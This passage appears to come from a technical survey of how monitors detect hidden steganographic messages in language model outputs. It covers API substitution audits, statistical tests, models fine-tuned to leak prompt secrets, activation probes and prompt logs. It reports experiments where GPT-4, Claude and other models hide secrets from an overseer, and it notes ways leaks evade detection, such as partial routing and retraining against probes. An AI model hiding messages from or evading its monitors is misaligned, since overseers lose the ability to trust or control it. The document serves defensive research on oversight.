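In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models at one of nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest, so an endpoint failed only if it differed significantly from both. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the declared Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. Liang, a co-author,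 helped found the company, and Gao and colleagues say they didn't share the work with any provider before publication.

None of these failures suggests a hidden message. The audit didn't establish their causes, which could include compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting. A monitor that treated a failed test as evidence of steganography would have flagged more than a third of these endpoints.

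### Why later audits allow for more than one honest system

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later raised doubts about the MMD test. In its experiments, the test's power to detect compression of a smaller model never reached 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate expected by chance at the 5% level. The paper also found large discrepancies between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributed them to differences in serving software. These results are less encouraging than the 77.4% median, but power depends on the model, the prompts and the kind of compression, so a monitor should measure it on its own system.

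Services that use another model for only some requests are harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a service that replaces the declared model H with a model R for a share ε of requests as the mixture (1 − ε)H + εR. The total variation distance from H is proportional to ε, while the MMD, which is a squared distance, is proportional to ε². Replacing 10% of requests therefore produces a hundredth of the MMD that replacing all of them would. An operator could route some requests to a leaking model in the same way.

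The paper excludes changes in temperature and decoding from its audit because they don't increase a service's profit when customers pay by the token. A monitor can't exclude them for this reason, since a sender of hidden messages may not be trying to save money.

Intermediaries may also pass identical requests to different providers. *KBF* (2026) collects its reference samples with the provider fixed and automatic rerouting switched off, and a monitor should do the same. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values into one verdict, so opposite errors on different prompts don't cancel out.

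*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for the differences between honest services. Its test calculates how many standard deviations each reply's surprise lies above the entropy under the declared model. It then fits one temperature to the whole batch so that these scores average about zero, and counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor tests 16 to 19 honest configurations with different temperatures, truncation settings, repetition penalties and prompts. The auditor finds the count that only 5% of honest batches exceed under each configuration, and uses the highest of these counts.

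The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints serving a Qwen or a Gemma model. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the main Qwen substitute in 33% of audits with short replies and 69% with longer ones. For Gemma, the detection rates were 89% and 100%. Gao's test and the rank-based test that Karvonen and colleagues describe had zero power on the short replies once their thresholds allowed for the same honest configurations. The developers of the new method adapted and ran both older tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

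One substitute, an older Qwen release served from its developer's own platform with default settings, was never detected at 10% replacement, even with 400 requests. The same release from another host was detected 93% of the time. The host's settings thus affected detection more than the choice of model did.

This test checks for a few replies that stand out from an otherwise normal batch. A sender that shifts every reply slightly would look more like a service with unusual settings, and fitting the temperature would remove part of the evidence.

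### Why the size of a shift doesn't identify a sender

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) argues that for fine-tuned senders, a monitor needs methods that don't rely on distribution shift. In the paper's scenario, an organisation runs an open model on its own machines to protect confidential data, unaware that someone has trained the model to leak secrets from its prompts. The monitor can inspect and query the model but doesn't have the key.

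Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to hide four-letter secrets in 32-token replies. Most versions stayed coherent. Their perplexity and KL divergence rose but remained within the range the researchers consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. The clearest exception was the fully fine-tuned Ministral, whose text was noticeably worse.

Westphal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a model's probabilities must change to make a chosen token the most likely one. In their example, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and making the second token the most likely requires a divergence of only 0.026 nats. They also calculate the bound for a code with ten bits per token and conclude that a large payload need not cause a suspicious shift.

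This example makes detection look harder than it would be. After the change, both tokens have a probability of about 0.40, so ordinary sampling would pick the intended one only 40% of the time. The message can be sent reliably only if the software always picks the most likely token. Almost all of the text would then be tokens to which the original model gives a probability of 0.3, and ordinary sampling from that model would produce four of those in a row less than 1% of the time. The 0.026 nats measures the change in the model, not the evidence in the text. The example also assumes that the required token is nearly always the second most likely, which is implausible for a code that divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups. The models in the experiments hid one bit per token.

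The main argument still holds, because honest fine-tuning can change the distribution just as much. The monitor therefore can't use the size of a shift to tell a leaking model from a customised one. It might be able to use the form of the shift, but only if it knows what the honest fine-tuning should have done. An operator that has the training data and settings could repeat the training on a clean copy of the base model and use the result as H. Honest training runs also differ from each other, so the operator would need several such copies to measure the variation.

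A loss of general ability is also an unreliable sign. Models trained only to leak scored 9 to 33 percentage points lower on average across four standard benchmarks. When a quarter of the training examples were ordinary instructions, models trained using small add-on sets of weights lost only about 3 to 7 points. A monitor might easily attribute a loss of that size to normal customisation.

### Probes on internal activations

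Westphal and colleagues looked for evidence inside the model instead. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers placed known secrets in 1,000 prompts of a kind the models hadn't seen in training and recorded activations while the models replied. They then used linear probes, which are simple formulas, to try to predict the secrets from the activations.

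The base model's activations also contain some information about the secret, because the secret is in its prompt. The monitor therefore has to compare the probe's accuracy on the suspected model with its accuracy on the base model. Probes on the later layers were up to 33% more accurate for the fine-tuned models than for the base models. When the monitor knew how the code assigned bits to tokens, it could predict individual bits from the last layer with 95 to 100% accuracy for most fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% for base models.

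A monitor that doesn't know the code can train a probe to predict a numerical representation of the whole secret. Such probes also separated most of the fine-tuned models from their base models, including those fine-tuned with ordinary instructions mixed in. They usually did so even in a control experiment where nobody could decode the secret from the text, although Ministral with all its weights trained was again an exception. The probes therefore detect how the model processes the secret, whether or not anyone can read the message.

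This method needs the suspected model's activations, so a customer of an API can't use it. The monitor must also guess what kind of information the model leaks in order to put suitable secrets in the test prompts. The comparison with base models doesn't show whether honest fine-tuning could have the same effect. A model trained to copy order numbers from its prompt into replies, for example, might also represent them more clearly than its base model does. Before accusing a model, a monitor should run the same probe on models with honest fine-tuning of this kind. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can make a leaking model evade such probes, but that changing the test data restored detection.

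A monitor that can query the model can also test for leaks without the base model's distribution or any activations. It keeps the prompt fixed except for the suspected secret and applies a two-sample test to the replies. In the meeting example, a prompt with a 0 produces only "noon" and "ten", and a prompt with a 1 produces only "nine" and "dawn", so a few replies to each are enough. An honest summary of a news article should hardly depend on an unrelated password in the prompt. If the summaries do depend on it, information about the password is reaching the output, which is more specific evidence than a general shift in the output distribution. But the test works only if the monitor varies the right part of the prompt and the model doesn't need an unknown trigger to leak the secret. A positive result also doesn't distinguish a deliberate leak from an honest model's harmless reaction to an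 odd string.

### The wrong reference created by a missing prompt

The last test depends on controlling the prompt. In ordinary monitoring the prompt may be unknown, and then even the right weights give the wrong reference. Suppose an operator uses two system prompts equally often, one for a team that meets at midday and one for a team with varied hours:

| Next token | Midday team | Varied hours | Average |
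|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| nine | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| ten | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| dawn | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A monitor that doesn't know which of the two prompts the system used can at best work with the average of their output distributions. But each announcement comes from only one of the prompts, and both prompts' distributions differ from the average.

To calculate the size of this error, write π(p) for the probability of prompt p, H(x|p) for the honest distribution given that prompt, and H̄(x) for the average over all prompts. The average divergence between text given its prompt and this prompt-free mixture is

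$$\sum_p \pi(p)\,D\bigl(H(\cdot|p)\,\|\,\bar H\bigr)=\sum_{p,x}\pi(p)H(x|p)\log\frac{\pi(p)H(x|p)}{\pi(p)\bar H(x)}=I(P;X)$$

The sum is the mutual information between prompt and text. The factor π(p) in the fraction cancels, but including it makes the numerator the joint probability of prompt and text and the denominator the product of their separate probabilities, as in the definition of mutual information. For the two prompts in the table, the mutual information is 0.28 bits per announcement, slightly more than the 0.26 bits that separated the crude scheme from H.

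Hiding a message doesn't change this result if the sender is perfectly secure for each prompt, because S(x|p) then equals H(x|p) and every term in the sum is the same. Honest text and stegotext therefore look equally anomalous. For other senders, the identity holds with S in place of H, but the mutual information may change. In the leaking model, the secret bit is part of the prompt and determines which pair of words can appear. This adds exactly one bit of mutual information per announcement. Mutual information measures how much the text depends on the prompt, and a useful assistant's replies depend heavily on the prompt.

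The mixture H̄ is the best reference that ignores the prompt. Any other such reference Q has a larger average divergence, I(P;X) + D(H̄||Q). Running the sender's weights with an empty prompt usually gives a worse reference than the mixture, because few deployed systems behave like a model without instructions.

A monitor that has a complete list of possible prompts can do much better on long texts by calculating the probability of the whole text under each prompt and then averaging, instead of averaging separately for each announcement. From several announcements in the same conversation, the monitor can soon infer which prompt is likely. Because H̄(x) is at least π(p)H(x|p), using the mixture instead of the actual prompt p lowers a text's log-probability by at most log(1/π(p)), however long the text is. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, that is about 10 bits.

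The monitor can allow for this by raising its alarm threshold. In the earlier example with a 1% difference per token, a threshold of 4.6 nats guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Adding ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, keeps that guarantee for every prompt on the list and increases the text needed from 23,000 to about 58,000 tokens. Raising the threshold this way doesn't work if the prompts contain private documents or long conversations, because nobody can list every possible prompt.

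*API-TAIL* reports that honest providers add default system prompts and usually don't document them. Its set of honest configurations includes one such prompt, and fitting the temperature corrects for part of the prompt's effect. But a prompt can also change the subject, the language or the preferred meeting time, and no choice of temperature can correct for those changes.

A monitor that can query the deployed system through its normal interface doesn't need to see a fixed system prompt. The prompt affects both old and new samples, so Gao and colleagues' test can compare a service with its own earlier output. This detects a change, but not a hidden channel that already existed when the monitor collected the first samples.

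### What a prompt log settles

With a complete log, the monitor can calculate H(x|p) for the prompt the system actually used, which removes the error from averaging over prompts. The log must record the exact input the model received. For example, software sometimes shortens a long conversation before passing it to the model, and a log of the full conversation would then give the wrong probabilities.

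A complete log also helps to expose an undeclared instruction. If the text fits the logged prompt much worse than text generated from that prompt alone usually does, something else may have influenced it. Detecting an extra instruction with a small effect still takes a lot of text. Whoever controls the serving software could log one prompt and send another, so the log is more trustworthy if a separate program that the sender can't alter records what reaches the model.

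A log can be accurate even when the prompt it records asks the model to use a code. The reply is then an ordinary sample given that prompt, so its PIT histogram is flat and its tokens match the seed. The evidence is in the prompt itself, which may not look like an instruction to hide anything. In a case study by Motwani and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent refused to give investment advice based on inside information until its context included background knowledge that it could share with the user but that the overseer supposedly lacked. A log would have recorded that knowledge, but a reader might not have recognised it as the basis for a code.

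A prompt log also can't reveal a program that replaces the sampler's random numbers, so the monitor still needs the controls on seeds and samplers described earlier.

### Models that improvise a code

The GPT-4 agent had no encoding program. Such a model samples its text from its own probabilities given its prompt, so in that sense it always preserves its distribution. For a monitor, the important comparison is between that text and what the model would have written without the hidden task.

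To match that distribution, a model would have to compute its ordinary probabilities and choose words in those proportions, using bits that look random. Motwani and colleagues argue that this is possible in theory because a large enough network can compute a cryptographic hash function and use its output in place of random numbers, but this doesn't show that training produces such a network.

GPT-4 was far from having this ability when tested. Asked to sample from its own distribution, it could sometimes list candidate words with probabilities and pick one, but it made up these probabilities instead of reporting the ones it actually used. In one published example, the five probabilities for a word add up to 1.10. GPT-4 also failed every attempt at standard symmetric-key encryption without a tool, although it succeeded when it could run Python code.

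Simpler attempts sometimes worked. Two GPT-4 agents tried to pass a secret word past an overseer, using recent Wikipedia paragraphs that the overseer hadn't seen. They hid and recovered the word undetected in 26% of runs, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-2. The other 74% includes failures to hide or recover the word, so it isn't the overseer's detection rate. The overseer was a language model reading the text, and a statistical comparison with honest samples might have detected more of the hidden words.

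In the harder of two tests in *NEST*, Karpov (2026) had newer models solve a problem covertly while answering an unrelated question. Karpov counted a success only if the hidden answer was correct, a monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops. Five Claude and GPT models succeeded in at most 11% of attempts for any combination of model and task, and most combinations had no successes. In 128 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem after writing full stops but not covertly, and the opposite never happened.

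Hiding a sequence that the model already had was easier. Of 34 models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, encoding 79% of the digits correctly in eight-digit sequences and 12% in 50-digit sequences. No model reproduced a whole sequence of 16 or more digits. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't notice the simple codes, but it saw only the reply and the unrelated question, so this result doesn't show that the codes were statistically undetectable.

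A monitor with honest samples could look for regularities that a reader overlooks. Suppose a code forces every sentence to have some feature that 60% of ordinary sentences have. If sentences are independent, all eight sentences of an ordinary reply would have the feature about 1.7% of the time, which isn't remarkable. Three such replies in a row would occur by chance about five times in a million. Even a monitor that searched for 1,000 different features would then expect only about 0.005 false matches.

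Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, show why a monitor shouldn't rely on another model to read the message. They collected 7,200 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each instructed to hide a private message. A separate program then tried to reconstruct the message from the text, and in 168 cases it succeeded where the receiving model had failed. An experiment that counted only successful deliveries would have missed these cases and underestimated the sender.

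The models sometimes encoded messages in patterns that their instructions hadn't specified. The program reconstructed 706 such messages, 675 of them from Gemini's replies. The researchers added some of the searches for these patterns after looking at the replies, so they call the findings exploratory. As a check, they ran the searches on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found no matches, which suggests a false-match rate below about 0.2% when the searcher already has the message. A monitor without the message would have to accept any plausible message as a match, so it would produce more false matches.

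Readers also differ greatly in how many messages they can recover. From the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. The choice of reader therefore matters for any test that depends on a trusted one, including the steganographic gap. Instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude Haiku's score on another set from 5 to 57 out of 72, so the readers differed partly in their ability to find the pattern. A correct answer also doesn't always show that the reader decoded the message. When the researchers changed one character of the encoded message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases, which suggests that it was often guessing a familiar word instead of reading the code.

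The experiments by Karpov and by Tailor and colleagues measure whether models can hide and recover messages, not whether they preserve the honest distribution. There is also reason to expect improvised codes to leave evidence, because a model that doesn't control the sampler can reliably choose a particular word only by making it almost certain. To write "nine" on purpose, the meeting assistant would have to raise the word's probability from 25% to perhaps 99%, which would cut the entropy at that position from 1.74 bits to about 0.1.

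A monitor with the weights and the full prompt can score the reply once with the suspected hidden task in the context and once without it, then look for words that were nearly certain in the first case but one of several options in the second. Copied passages and strict formatting rules produce the same pattern, so the monitor has to compare the result with honest replies to similar prompts. If the model learned the code in training, there is no hidden task to remove from the context, so the monitor has to compare the model with an earlier version. Ordinary fine-tuning may account for the difference between them.
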